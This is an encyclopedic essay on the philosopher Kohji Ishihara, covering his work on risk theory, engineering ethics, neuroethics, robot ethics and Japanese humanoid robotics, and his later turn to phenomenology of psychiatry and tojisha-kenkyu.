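# Kohji Ishihara: philosopher of technology, robot ethics and psychiatry

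## Ishihara's career and his early work on risk, engineering and the brain

Kohji Ishihara (石原孝二) is a Japanese philosopher and a professor at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. He became known for his work in the philosophy of technology, on engineers, risk, brain science and robots, but since about 2012 he has worked mainly on psychiatry. His entry in the University of Tokyo's staff directory, *ISHIHARA Kohji*, still gives his specialty as the philosophy of science and technology, although the research themes it lists are the philosophy of psychiatry and of mental health care.

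Phenomenology, which runs through most of this work, is the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view. Edmund Husserl founded it in the early twentieth century. Ishihara has also worked in two branches of applied ethics, roboethics and neuroethics. Roboethics deals with designing, building and using robots, and the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word in 2002. Neuroethics covers brain research and techniques that read or change the brain.

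Ishihara took a BA in philosophy at Waseda University in 1991, then an MA (1993) and a doctorate (1996) at the University of Tokyo. After a year of part-time teaching at Kanto-Gakuin University, he joined Hokkaido University in April 1997 as associate professor of ethics and stayed until March 2008. These dates come from his University of Tokyo departmental page, *ISHIHARA, Kohji*. He then returned to Tokyo as an associate professor and became a full professor in 2018.

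*ISHIHARA KOHJI*, his entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, lists 33 projects, ten of which he led. The first three he led dealt with artifacts (2003–05), engineering societies and their codes of ethics (2006–07) and roboethics (2009–11). In 2012 he started two more, one on the treatment and prevention of mental illness in young people and one on the concept of mental illness itself. Four of the five since then concern mental health care, including the current one, on a human rights model of such care (2025–27). The project on young people connected the 2012 shift to his earlier work, since it was still neuroethics and took up a problem about risk that he had been working on in other settings since 2004.

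### Makers, users and the measurement of risk

The artifacts project took its method from Husserl, who used "intentionality" to mean that consciousness is always directed at something. Fear, for example, is always fear of something. Analysing a machine in these terms means asking what people have in mind when they make or use it. Such work was already under way in Tokyo. In 1996, Murata had set out in *技術哲学における現象学的展開の可能性と必要性* to develop a phenomenological philosophy of technology, and questioned the habit of treating technology as applied knowledge. On Murata's view, knowledge depends on skill, because applying any rule takes a skill that knowledge of rules cannot supply. Ishihara later joined Murata's project on phenomenology and the design of environments (2009–12).

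According to his KAKEN report for 2004, Ishihara gave a paper on artifacts and intentionality in Hong Kong, edited a special feature on ethics teaching for the journal of Japan's electrical engineers, and prepared a talk on the design of living things. He also published a long article, "Risk Analysis and Society", in the July 2004 issue of the journal *Shisō*. Among other topics, it discussed how designers and manufacturers perceive a product's risks differently from ordinary users.

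He went back over the article's main arguments in a University of Tokyo lecture eight years later, Ishihara (2012), in *リスク論の再構築に向けて* ("Toward a reconstruction of risk theory"). The lecture starts from the standard quantitative definition:

risk = probability of a harmful event × size of the damage

On this definition, a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 lives and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives both equal one expected death. Ishihara warned that frequent small harms and rare large ones cannot be compared so simply, and research on how people perceive risk developed around that difficulty.

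In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the acceptable level of risk from people's behaviour, for instance from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times more readily than involuntary ones, and that acceptability rises with the cube of the benefit. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues objected that this method relies too heavily on the market, assumes that people act rationally, and fails to distinguish the risks people run from those they ought to run. They also suspected that the difference in acceptance between voluntary and involuntary risks has to do with whether people have a say over the risk.

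Ishihara concluded from this research that both laypeople and experts are biased. Laypeople tend to overestimate risks that are sensational, dreadful or unfamiliar. Experts tend to underestimate human error, slow cumulative effects and the failure of whole systems, and they put too much trust in scientific knowledge. The experts' bias matters more for policy, because if only the public erred, regulators could educate the public and rely on the experts' estimates.

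Ishihara traced risk analysis to the mathematics of probability, medicine's success in finding the causes of disease, and decision theory developed for war and business. It is used to choose the action with the highest expected utility when nobody can work out cause and effect with certainty. From the late 1960s, American agencies combined it with cost–benefit analysis, and the resulting risk–cost–benefit analysis became a tool of technology assessment and environmental policy.

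Ishihara collected four rights-based objections to that tool and gave a possible reply to each. The first objection is that the method adds up values that have no common measure. The reply is that resources are limited, nobody can allocate them well without some such comparison, and the "value of a statistical life" is not a price on anyone's life. The second is that the method violates the right not to be harmed by others. The reply is that every human activity may harm someone, and new technology is itself a means of reducing risk. The third is that the method lets harm fall on people who are unusually sensitive to a hazard, and the reply is that analysts can build that variation into their estimates. The fourth is that it distributes risks, costs and benefits unfairly, and the reply is that policy can take environmental justice into account.

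The replies on sensitivity and fairness are concessions, since they add to the method what the critics said was missing. The reply on harm is the weakest, because the fact that all activity carries some risk to others does not settle which risks one party may impose on another without asking. Ishihara also pointed out that the calculation depends on risk estimates, which may be unreliable, and none of the replies addresses this problem.

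Decision theorists have long disagreed about what to do when estimates are poor, and the 2004 article discussed this dispute through John Rawls and John Harsanyi. Under Rawls's maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to technology, this means society decides from the position of the most vulnerable group. Harsanyi's Bayesian rule weights each outcome by its subjective probability and maximises expected utility. Harsanyi objected that maximin treats a catastrophe as certain however improbable it is, so that a one-in-a-billion disaster can outweigh any benefit. In the lecture, Ishihara compared both rules with a less demanding idea, Herbert Simon's bounded rationality. Simon's decision-maker searches until an option is good enough, raising the standard when good options are easy to find and lowering it when they are not.

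The precautionary principle is the best-known policy answer to poor estimates, and Ishihara distinguished two versions. The strong version forbids an action until someone has shown that it does no harm. The weak version only rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for failing to prevent a possible harm. The Delaney Clause, an American law of 1958, shows the harm a strict rule can do. It banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, and it also applied to pesticide residues in processed food. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, the clause blocked new pesticides that were safer than those already on the market. Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996.

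By 2012 Ishihara had added his own argument about what he called the dilemma of the concept of risk. "Managing" a risk can mean calculating it in order to decide rationally, or reducing it. The frequency theory defines probability by how often an event occurs over repeated trials, and Karl Popper's propensity theory defines it as a tendency of the conditions that produce the event. Under both theories, calculating a risk requires the conditions to stay the same, but people who are reducing the risk keep changing them.

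Nuclear power shows the difficulty in figures. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011 Japan's Cabinet Office estimated how often reactors suffer severe accidents, and Ishihara set out its results:

| Basis of the estimate | Severe accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| International safety target, assumed for new reactors | 0.00001 |
| World record, Fukushima as one accident | 0.00021 |
| World record, Fukushima as three accidents | 0.00035 |
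| Japanese record, Fukushima as one accident | 0.00067 |
| Japanese record, Fukushima as three accidents | 0.0020 |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest. Part of the spread depends on whether the three reactors that failed in one tsunami count as one accident or three. The Cabinet Office also noted that using any of the historical rates assumes that operators will keep running the same old reactors without the safety measures the accident taught them to take. The historical rates therefore describe a policy that nobody proposed. Ishihara's argument counts against presenting a single figure as *the* risk of a technology, but it does not make measurement pointless. He granted that one can gauge the effect of management to some extent.

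### Engineers and what they owe the public

Engineering ethics was a new subject in Japan when Ishihara took it up. In *「技術者倫理教育」とは何か また何であるべきか*, Todayama (2007) traced engineering ethics courses to the introduction of accreditation schemes for engineering degrees and described the teaching, after nearly ten years, as chaos.

Ishihara's main contribution to the field is a short argument in *リスクコミュニケーションと技術者倫理* ("Risk communication and engineering ethics") (Ishihara 2006). Engineering ethics puts public safety first, and its literature mostly borrowed the idea of informed consent from medicine when it discussed information about risk. Ishihara argued that informed consent does not fit engineering because it presupposes that the people giving and receiving the information meet face to face, as doctor and patient do. An engineer who designs a bridge never meets most of the people who will cross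 it. He proposed replacing informed consent with a form of risk communication suited to engineering.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but communication by itself doesn't give the public the veto that consent gives a patient, so much depends on what the communication contains. In the 2012 lecture Ishihara used a list from the US National Research Council, which covers the nature of the risk, the benefits and who gets them, the alternatives, the uncertainties and the data behind them, and the name of whoever manages the risk and answers for it. He also cited a contrast between a technical model of risk analysis, which emphasizes efficiency and expertise, and a democratic one, which gives weight to people's experience and social values.

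Ishihara drew examples of how communication goes wrong from Japanese officials, and grouped three of them under the heading "safe to begin with". In September 2001 inspectors found a cow in Chiba with suspected BSE, or mad cow disease. Five days later it emerged that the carcass, which officials had reported as burned, had been made into meat-and-bone meal and was being stored in warehouses. In October two ministries announced that the beef in the shops was safe to begin with, and that they would now test every animal so that people could feel at ease. In 2012 the health ministry cut the radiation dose allowed from food from five millisieverts a year to one, while maintaining that food within the old limit was already safe. The third example is an article that affirmed that strict regulation had made nuclear plants safe, then described new plans for severe accidents. In each case the reassurance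 left the public unable to tell what risk the new measure was meant to reduce.

In a 2006–07 project, Ishihara turned from communication to institutions and studied how engineering societies put their codes of ethics into practice. A code demands a lot of individual engineers if no procedures support it. According to the summary in KAKEN, he and his collaborators surveyed American and Japanese textbooks and interviewed ethics officers at two American societies, Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers and the Dutch royal institution of engineers. They recorded how many disciplinary cases those bodies had handled, how the cases ended and how the helplines for members worked. In Japan, they checked which societies had an ethics committee and who sat on it. In the *2007 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, Ishihara also reported an interview with a former president of the section on social implications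 at the IEEE, the international electrical engineers' body, and a workshop with two scholars from Taiwan. He thought the results made it possible to propose designs for systems that put ethics codes into practice.

With Takahiko Nitta and Nobuo Kurata, who both led research projects on ethics at Hokkaido, Ishihara edited *科学技術倫理を学ぶ人のために* (2005), a textbook of nearly 300 pages whose title means "For those who study the ethics of science and technology". He wrote the chapter on how experts assess technological risks and how people perceive them. He then edited *科学技術倫理学の展開* (2009) with the philosopher Tetsuya Kono (河野哲也), who also edited a book on psychiatry with him in 2016. Ishihara's University of Tokyo staff page *Ishihara, Kohji* gives the 2009 book's English title as *Progress of Ethics of Technology*. Its chapters include one by Kurata on therapeutic cloning, one by a colleague on information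 ethics, and one by Ishihara on neuroethics.

### Neuroethics, from brain images to prevention

Ishihara was working on neuroethics by 2006. That September, at a conference of East Asian phenomenologists in Tokyo, he gave a paper called "Brain Reading and Phenomenological Investigation", with a subtitle about brain imaging and the "constitution" of psychic reality. Brain reading means inferring from brain images what a person perceives, thinks or intends. "Constitution" is Husserl's term for how something comes to count as an object for a subject. Ishihara's topic was thus how brain imaging helps shape what counts as mental reality, rather than how accurate the scans are. When a scan conflicts with a person's own report, someone has to decide which to treat as evidence of what the person feels.

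A programme at the University of Tokyo's centre for philosophy (UTCP), described in the centre's *Brain Sciences and Ethics*, also took up more familiar questions about mind-reading, the medical enhancement of intelligence and the threat that brain science might pose to belief in free will. Ishihara contributed an article on enhancement and society to one of the centre's booklets in 2009.

In a 2007 paper, Ishihara called for a comparative study of neuroethics in its cultural and institutional settings. The Japan Science and Technology Agency published the paper in the proceedings of Japan's first international neuroethics workshop. Tamami Fukushi (福士珠美), who would soon work with Ishihara on roboethics, began a career in neuroethics at one of the agency's institutes. According to the biographical note in Fukushi (2024), Fukushi also organised Asia's first international symposium on the subject.

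The 2012–13 project applied neuroethics to the treatment and prevention of mental illness in children and adolescents. Its keywords in KAKEN include early intervention, autism and the hormone oxytocin. In 2012, Ishihara and Ryoji Sato published a paper on the ethics of early intervention in schizophrenia. The paper discusses the "at-risk mental state", a label for people whose mild or passing symptoms suggest that psychosis may follow. It also discusses the ambiguity of "early intervention", which can mean promptly treating someone who has become psychotic or treating someone who has not and may never become so.

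The second meaning raises the same problems as the 2004 article, but about treating teenagers rather than about power stations. A clinician has to weigh an uncertain probability of serious illness against the certain burdens of treatment, and the person who bears those burdens may be too young to have much say. Drug treatment made the issue pressing. At UTCP's *Ethical Issues in Psychiatry Workshop* (2013), which Ishihara's grant paid for, one speaker compared the use of psychotropic drugs in children and adolescents in the United States and Japan, and the psychiatrist Masafumi Mizuno spoke on the ethics of early intervention in psychosis. In November 2016, Ishihara spoke to a Japanese society for mental health and prevention about the philosophical and ethical problems of preventing psychosis.

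## Robot ethics and the question of what robots should be

Ishihara took up robots while he was still working on neuroethics. His roboethics project of 2009–11 had a grant of 4.29 million yen, according to KAKEN. He worked on it with the roboticists Atsuo Takanishi and Jorge Solis; Maika Nakao, a doctoral student who wrote on robots in Japanese popular culture; and Bernhard Irrgang, a philosopher of technology in Dresden. The project's main result is Ishihara's chapter "Roboethics and the Synthetic Approach". He had written it by spring 2012, and it came out in Funk and Irrgang's *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2014).

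### From building robots to choosing a society

In the synthetic approach, researchers try to understand humans by building machines that reproduce human abilities. A researcher who wants to understand walking can measure muscles and joints, or can build a machine that walks and learn from how it falls. Ishihara's argument starts from the method of building. If people build in order to understand, they have to decide what to build, and he wanted roboticists to face that question openly.

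Ishihara saw three possible answers to the question of what robots should be. Researchers who want to reproduce and extend one part of human capability should build servants, which are tools under human control. Those who want to reproduce the abilities people use with one another will build "buddies" that communicate with people and help them in daily life. Those who want to reproduce humanity as a whole, to find out what a human being is, will build androids that nobody can tell from humans. Roboticists disagree about which of these to build, and the public may disagree with all of them. Ishihara concluded that roboethics has to discuss what kind of society and human relationships people want robots to bring about.

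Most accounts of roboethics began with a list of problems. Veruggio had listed six areas: jobs, effects on society, health care, unequal access, deliberate abuse and law. Ishihara thought that only law and the effects on society raise problems specific to robots. The legal problem is who is responsible for harm done by a machine that acts on its own. The social effects include dependence on robots and a change in how people see themselves, because a robot works as a "mirror" of humanity. He left out military robots because other technologies also have military uses, which is a weak reason to set aside what many robot ethicists consider the most pressing issue.

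Ishihara had already argued for roboethics as a separate subject in December 2010, when he and Tamami Fukushi edited a special issue of the journal *Accountability in Research*. Their introduction grouped it with neuroethics and nanoethics as a field that tries to discuss a technology's problems before the public meets them. Ishihara summarised the case in his final grant report of May 2012. Factory robots repeat fixed tasks, but the "social robots" developed since the late 1990s deal with people in the open world. They complicate the old questions of safety and liability, and they may alter human relationships. In the 2010 special issue, Solis and Takanishi reported that humanoid researchers and the people expected to use their robots had different ideas of the robots' impact, which supports Ishihara's claim that roboticists cannot settle the aims of robotics among themselves.

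His argument still has a gap, because choosing which robots to build for research doesn't settle which robots society will use. A laboratory can build an android to study how people react to faces without anyone putting androids in homes. The project began with the expectation that companies would soon sell humanoids, which would have closed the gap, but Ishihara conceded in the report that a humanoid industry would take more time. The idea of the mirror helps, since an android that never leaves the laboratory may still change what people think a human being is. Servants fit the argument least well, because an engineer who builds a stronger arm is interested in the arm itself and may learn nothing about people from it. Ishihara's three types therefore work better as a classification of roboticists' aims than as a consequence of the synthetic approach.

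### The evidence from Japanese robotics

According to Ishihara, Japanese humanoid researchers followed the synthetic approach from the beginning, decades before they had a name for it. Ichirô Katô set out to build complete humanoids at Waseda University, and by 1973 his laboratory had built WABOT-1, the world's first full-scale humanoid. Katô said it had roughly the intelligence of a one-and-a-half-year-old child, and he hoped to develop a "personal robot" for service work. Masahiro Mori, another pioneer, wrote in 1968 that understanding humans required making them as well as analysing them, even if one made only an eye or a finger.

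Researchers in Britain and the United States usually worked on either the mind or the body. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and must decide whether it is a person or a computer. Typing excludes physical abilities from the test, and Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Ralph Mosher of General Electric worked on the body. He built a four-legged walking machine in the 1960s and wanted robots to extend human strength while people supplied the judgment.

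Rodney Brooks at MIT later brought the two together. He first built insect-like robots that walked without a central model of their surroundings. In 1993 he and his colleagues began Cog, a humanoid upper body, on the theory that human intelligence develops through a body and contact with others. Brooks recalled that hardly any humanoid robots had existed outside science fiction by then, and named Waseda as the exception.

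Japanese roboticists shared a method but built different robots. Mori distinguished robots as buddies from robots as slaves, and said that the human-looking buddies were not his goal. He gave a reason in the 1970 essay that introduced the "uncanny valley". People feel more affinity for a robot as it becomes more like a human, until the likeness is close but imperfect, when affinity suddenly collapses. An artificial hand can have this effect, and Mori recommended making it plainly artificial rather than more lifelike. Ishihara observed that Japan's big companies followed this advice. Honda's P2 (1996) and ASIMO (2000), for example, move like people but have unmistakably robotic faces.

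Susumu Tachi also wanted robots to remain different from people, but for reasons of responsibility. He proposed three safeguards:

- "Safety intelligence" lets a robot detect where people are, predict what will happen if it obeys a command, and refuse a dangerous one.
- "Non-anonymity" means that everyone can identify the human who is operating the robot.
- Robots should be "shadows" (*bunshin*) of their users, and never "Others" with a will and emotions of their own.

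Ishihara renamed the shadows "servants". The first safeguard is in tension with the third, because a robot that may refuse an order is not fully under its user's control. Whoever writes the rules for refusal has some of that control, and non-anonymity should cover that person too.

Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University built the kind of lifelike androids that Mori had advised against. From 2001 he produced them with a company that made robots for museums, including one moulded on his daughter and one on himself. Ishiguro treats the uncanny feeling as a clue to how people recognise each other as human. He also believes that a robot can reproduce the human mind, but that anyone who took such a robot apart would find only machinery and programs. He thinks people project minds onto robots, and that humans have no "evident" mind either.

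Ishihara classed this as a kind of reductionism. He had raised a broader version of the point in a 2007 paper reconsidering the critique of AI by Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who used phenomenology to argue that intelligence depends on a body and on practical skills that no set of explicit rules can capture. Ishihara later recalled suggesting in the paper that the synthetic approach is itself, roughly, a form of reductionism. If he was right, giving machines bodies answers only part of Dreyfus's critique. Brooks no longer relied on the disembodied rules that Dreyfus attacked, but he still explained human intelligence through mechanisms that an engineer can assemble.

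In a talk in Copenhagen in March 2012, Ishihara named two further dangers in using robots to study human development. Robots allow interventions that researchers could hardly carry out on people, but researchers may come to favour theories that engineers can implement. They may also commit what he called the "synthetic fallacy", presumably the assumption that if a machine reproduces an ability, humans must produce it in the same way.

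### How far the history can be trusted

Ishihara said that he was discussing only "several leading researchers", not Japanese robotics as a whole. This caveat is important because Katô and Mori together proposed the research project on artificial hands from which the Society of Biomechanisms Japan grew in 1968, so their shared enthusiasm for synthesis is hardly independent evidence of a national approach. The chapter also barely mentions the engineers who made Japan's industrial robots. Ishihara interviewed robot researchers in Japan in 2010, according to KAKEN, and his *2009 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* mentions an earlier trial interview with Takanishi, but the chapter relies on published writings. He also granted that calling robotics synthetic is not very informative if all engineering is synthetic.

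Ishihara's account also leaves out earlier work by philosophers. He suggested that robot ethics became an academic topic in about 2004, when Veruggio's circle held the first international symposium on it. Shinpei Okamoto's *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot ethics in Japan", 2013) starts with a 1971 book by the philosopher Natsuhiko Yoshida. Yoshida imagined robots that talk and think like people and considered three possible results. People might lose their belief in anything transcendent, a few managers might come to rule everyone else, or all of humanity, freed from labour, might compete fiercely for creative originality. Yoshida was already discussing future societies in the way Ishihara called for forty years later.

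Okamoto also described Minao Kukita's 2010 proposal to apply the synthetic approach to ethics by trying to build morality into machines to learn how human morality arises. Ishihara's approach was thus part of a larger Japanese discussion. Okamoto thought Ishihara and Fukushi's introduction was very useful for seeing what the new field was about.

Ishihara listed religion, culture, industry, the habits of university laboratories and the influence of manga as possible reasons why humanoids came mainly from Japan, without choosing among them. In November 2010 he and Irrgang held a workshop in Dresden on robotics in Germany and Japan. The programme in UTCP's *Future of Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2010) lists talks by Ishihara, Solis and Nakao alongside German, Dutch and Indian speakers. Irrgang was less cautious than Ishihara in TU Dresden's announcement, *Haben Pflegeroboter eine Seele?*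 (2010) ("Do care robots have a soul?"). He said that Shinto ideas survive in Japan, that the line between living and lifeless things is unclear there, and that people therefore attribute souls to machines.

The philosopher Makoto Kureha compared claims of this kind with survey results in the 2022 lecture *ロボットと社会* ("Robots and society"). The surveys give some support to the idea that Japanese people are more willing to say that objects can have souls, but little to the idea that they are fonder of robots. In a seven-country study, Americans had the most positive attitudes, and Japanese respondents were less positive than the researchers expected. Another study found Japanese and European students equally favourable, although Japanese respondents showed a relatively strong preference for humanoids. Kureha also cited historical work against the belief that the Japanese have always lived in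 harmony with nature, which the religious explanation depends on. This evidence counts against Irrgang's account and makes Ishihara's refusal to pick a cause seem sensible.

Honda (2022) wrote in *From Engineering Ethics to Robot Ethics* that Japan had fallen behind other developed countries in robot development since the 2005 Aichi Expo, partly because it had been slow to examine the ethical issues.

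### Whether ethics can settle the question of robot minds

Ishihara separated the ethical question of whether it would be right to give a robot a mind from the philosophical question of whether a robot can have one. He expected social and ethical restrictions to prevent anyone from developing robots with minds indistinguishable from human minds, and he took this to mean that ethics answers the philosophical question. He gave this unusual answer in a footnote to the chapter, and it goes back to a 2008 essay.

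Read literally, the conclusion does not follow. Many countries forbid the cloning of human beings, but that doesn't show whether cloning would work. A barrier to making something shows at most that nobody will make it. A perfectly effective ban would leave open whether a machine could have a mind if someone built it, and would also prevent anyone from finding out by trying.

The prediction is also doubtful. Restrictions of this kind work only if nearly everyone follows them, and Ishihara's chapter describes researchers with incompatible aims. Tachi rejected robots with wills, but the roboticist Minoru Asada, whom Ishihara quoted, believed that robots with *kokoro* (mind) would come some day. Asada added that such a mind might differ from a human one, a case Ishihara's prediction does not cover. Regulators would also need a way to recognise a mind before they could forbid it.

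Okamoto described how the philosopher Masao Kurosaki came to think of intelligence as arising in a being's relations with others, and how Shôzô Ômori asked whether people could treat a robot as having a soul. The footnote makes more sense if having a mind consists partly in being treated as having one, because a society that refuses to treat robots this way then helps to settle whether they have minds. Ishihara did not make this argument in the chapter, and it has a serious drawback, since it implies that a human being whom everyone refused to recognise would also have less of a mind.

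Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* worked out how engineers might program moral judgment into computers. In a second paper, *ロボット開発をめぐる二つの倫理学* (2013), Okamoto criticised them for hardly asking whether anyone should build such machines. Deborah Johnson, who also criticised this programme, feared that designers who call a machine a moral agent will escape responsibility for what it does, and Tachi's argument for shadows rests on much the same fear.

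### Care robots

Care was the most immediate use for the robots Ishihara was discussing, and he organised debate about it from the start. The announcement of his Tokyo workshop on 28 November 2009 opens with the rapid development of robots for care and medicine (UTCP, 2009). Takanori Shibata, whose team had been developing therapy robots since 1993, spoke there about fitting them into social systems. The 2010 special issue included a Dutch study of the future of the "robotic caretaker". The study used vision assessment, a method that examines the future a technology's promoters have in mind. This is close to what Ishihara asked of roboethics, though his own chapter does not discuss care robots separately.

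An example that is not Ishihara's shows how his three types would apply. Suppose an 85-year-old woman who lives alone is to have a robot to help her wash, take her pills and pass the evening. If the robot is a servant of Tachi's kind, it lifts her when she presses a button, stops before it traps her arm, and displays the name of the care worker who is responsible for it. It offers no company, so her family or paid carers still have to visit.

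A companion robot asks its user how she slept and remembers her sister's name. She may be happier, but she may also call her sister less, and her family may visit less often because she no longer seems lonely. The robot's maker also gains power over her. Kureha mentioned that a company could tell customers that the robot they love has expensive needs.

As an android, it might look like a nurse or her late husband. That could comfort her, but if she develops dementia, she may not know that she is talking to a machine.

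All three designs could pass the same safety inspection. They differ in who keeps her company and in whether she knows what she is talking to, and choosing between them is hard without some view of how old people ought to live. The example supports Ishihara's main point, though the list may be too short. Kureha described a "weak robot" in the style of the roboticist Michio Okada, a litter bin that cannot pick up litter but gestures until a passer-by does it. A care robot on this model might ask the woman to water the plants, giving her something to do for someone else. In 2023 Kureha proposed "critical robotics", the practice of building robots to question the values a society accepts.

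In the chapter, Ishihara agreed with Ishiguro that robots with human-level abilities were unlikely in the near future, and therefore judged that the ethical issues they would raise were not urgent. He added that philosophical views about robot minds could influence research and so already deserved serious attention. By 2025 the forecast was out of date on conversation. Systems such as ChatGPT could converse fluently without a body, so the ability had come by Turing's route rather than Katô's. Robot bodies were taking longer to develop. In June 2025 the University of Tokyo roboticist Hajime Asama was still lecturing on the problems of bringing robots into society. One of his slides showed a ranking of society's needs for robots, which he credited to ChatGPT, with care, conversation and emotional support first. An old person can come to depend on a machine for company whether or not it can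 walk or has a mind, so the ethical questions about companion machines were more urgent than Ishihara's remark about human-level robots suggested.

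## Tojisha-kenkyu and the phenomenological community

In his work on early intervention, Ishihara discussed what clinicians may do to young people at risk of psychosis. In a September 2012 paper for a conference of East Asian phenomenologists at Peking University, he first considered whether anyone else can know what psychosis is like for the person who has it. He answered that question more fully the next year in *精神病理学から当事者研究へ* ("From Psychopathology to Tojisha-kenkyu"), drawing on a practice that people with mental illness had started in a small town in Hokkaido.

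### How tojisha-kenkyu works

*Tojisha* is Japanese for the person directly concerned, here someone living with a mental illness or disability, and *kenkyu* means research. In tojisha-kenkyu, people with mental illness study their own difficulties together. It began in February 2001 at Urakawa Bethel House, a community centre in the fishing town of Urakawa. Satsuki Ayaya, an autistic researcher who has practised tojisha-kenkyu since 2006, described its origins in the doctoral thesis *当事者研究の誕生* ("The Birth of Tojisha-Kenkyu"). Fishing was in decline, and many of the town's patients with schizophrenia had left for a city to study or work, fallen ill and come home. They lived with ageing parents, kept out of sight and went in and out of hospital, and diagnosis and drugs had helped them little.

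Ayaya traced the practice to two traditions that seem to contradict each other. Ikuyoshi Mukaiyachi, a social worker who came to Urakawa in 1978, had encountered the disability movement as a student. Its members wanted to regain power taken from them and to change society. The psychiatrist Toshiaki Kawamura brought addiction treatment methods used alongside Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members begin by admitting that they are powerless and take no position on public issues. Ayaya argued that people marginalized by both movements needed both attitudes at once. Ishihara's histories mention the two traditions, but Ayaya noted that they do not explain how these led to tojisha-kenkyu in Urakawa.

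Participants may choose any theme and method, but Mukaiyachi identified five steps, which Ishihara's co-editor Tetsuya Kono listed in *対話による人間の回復* ("Restoring humanity through dialogue"):

1. The group separates the problem from the person. Someone "who keeps exploding" becomes someone who wants to stop exploding and cannot.
2. The person chooses a name for the condition, such as "schizophrenia, devil type". The medical diagnosis still stands, but the new name expresses what the trouble means to the person who has it.
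3. The group looks for the pattern in how the trouble starts and develops.
4. Together they work out what the person could do about it, and practise.
5. The person tries this in daily life and reports back, and the group shares the results with others.

In a review of Bethel House's 2005 book, the disaster researcher Katsuya Yamori (2019) took the names seriously, though they may look childish. One member who studied sudden outbursts wrote about "guests" and sorted them into kinds, including a "meddling" one. Yamori saw such a name as evidence that the speaker had begun to look at the problem as a researcher would. *Creating "Idiom of Distress" Collaboratively* (Urano, Mizukawa and Nakamura, 2016) analyses how participants in a session create their expressions for distress together.

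Bethel House's motto for the practice, "by oneself, together", comes from two words Husserl liked, *Selbstdenker* (someone who thinks for themselves) and *synphilosophein* (to philosophise together). The philosopher Toru Tani combined them into the Japanese phrase in a 2002 introduction to phenomenology, and Mukaiyachi borrowed the phrase from him. As Ishihara pointed out, Husserl meant only the few colleagues he thought promising, whereas anyone willing to face their own suffering and study it with others can join in tojisha-kenkyu.

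### Why Ishihara rejected empathy

Karl Jaspers, a German psychiatrist who later became a philosopher, introduced phenomenology into psychiatry. In *General Psychopathology* (1913) he wanted to establish how patients experience their illness, and his main tool was empathy. The doctor listens to the patient's descriptions, observes outward signs and tries to picture the patient's state of mind as vividly as possible. Jaspers called this "static understanding". In "genetic understanding", the doctor follows how one mental state grows out of another, as anger grows out of an insult. What the doctor cannot understand in either way needs a causal explanation, usually in terms of the brain.

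Ishihara objected that doctors can empathise only with what resembles their own experience. Jaspers came close to admitting this when he wrote that understanding concerns "myself" in the other person. He hoped to extend the reach of understanding, but in the end he classed schizophrenia as beyond it and left the illness to causal explanation. Ishihara concludes that Jaspers describes the patient's experience as edited by a healthy observer to make it intelligible.

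Jaspers could accept this limit because he regarded phenomenology as preparatory work that sorts and names experiences before psychiatrists explain them. A psychiatrist may be able to label a hallucination reliably without knowing what it is like to have one. Ishihara's criticism is a serious problem for Jaspers's claim to grasp experience from within, but a much smaller one for the use of his categories in diagnosis.

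A later group of psychiatrists, including Ludwig Binswanger, Medard Boss, Wolfgang Blankenburg and Bin Kimura, gave phenomenology a larger role. In their tradition, known as phenomenological psychopathology, they studied the structure of experience in mental illness to understand human experience in general, and vice versa. They drew on Martin Heidegger's idea of "being-in-the-world", that people always find themselves already among things and other people. They also drew on Husserl's attempt to explain how separate people come to share one world. In his account, each person perceives from a particular position, like the zero point of a coordinate system, and knows that others have their own. By exchanging judgments, they arrive at things that exist for all of them.

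Husserl thought this exchange possible because people have similar, normally functioning bodies. He believed they can understand an abnormal experience only as a modification of a normal one. In a manuscript, he excluded young children and the mentally ill from the "we" who share the world, except so far as they take part in what normal adults do. Ishihara acknowledged a more generous reading of Husserl, on which people need the abnormal as a contrast to have any idea of the normal. But he argued that even on that reading, the mentally ill do not help to constitute the common world.

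Binswanger wanted to find what underlies the distinction between health and illness, but he too described mental illness as an alteration of being-in-the-world. He wrote about a deluded patient, Aline, whose life was painfully entangled with other people's. He warned readers not to mistake this for mutual understanding, because her delusion was a failure to constitute a common world.

Boss replied in 1957 that being-in-the-world cannot change, since it underlies everything a person does. Kimura sided with Binswanger, and attributed Boss's view to loyalty to Heidegger and too little experience of severe schizophrenia. Ishihara defended Boss by reading him as saying that someone with schizophrenia never stops existing in the world with others, not that ill and healthy people experience things alike. But Ishihara used only the part of Boss's view that he needed. In the passage Ishihara quoted,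 Boss also hoped that the company of a healthy doctor would bring the patient to a "normal" way of dealing with people and things, so Boss still treated the doctor as the standard.

These psychiatrists often described their research as something that happens between doctor and patient, but only the doctors published the results. Ishihara concluded that what they recorded was the psychiatrist's experience of the patient. The patients may also have been holding back. Yamori quoted Kawamura as saying that patients who complain of strong voices get more drugs, so they learn to keep quiet, and that the "silent" psychiatric patient is someone who has adapted to the hospital.

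### Building a common world

Ishihara kept one of Husserl's ideas, that experience and the world belong together. Through experience, a world takes shape for the person who has it. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had hoped for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe an experience, such as a bat's, to those who cannot have it. Ishihara thought that Nagel, like Jaspers, treated experience as content that one can extract and describe separately. If Husserl was right, grasping another person's experience means grasping how it helps to form a world. Ishihara argued that only someone who works with that person to build a shared world can do this, as the two adjust their ways of experiencing to each other.

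Ishihara gave up Husserl's concept of the normal adult, because nobody can define such a person or draw a clear line between health and illness. Everyone experiences things somewhat differently, and the common world exists because people keep adjusting these differences. When someone's differences are large and the adjustment fails, others label that person mentally ill and shut them out.

A phenomenological community, in Ishihara's sense, consists of people who build a common world while aware that they experience things differently. He distinguished three types, though he was unsure how useful the division was:

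- Type I has only tojisha as members.
- Type II adds people with a direct stake, such as family, support staff, professionals and researchers.
- Type III also admits people with no direct stake.

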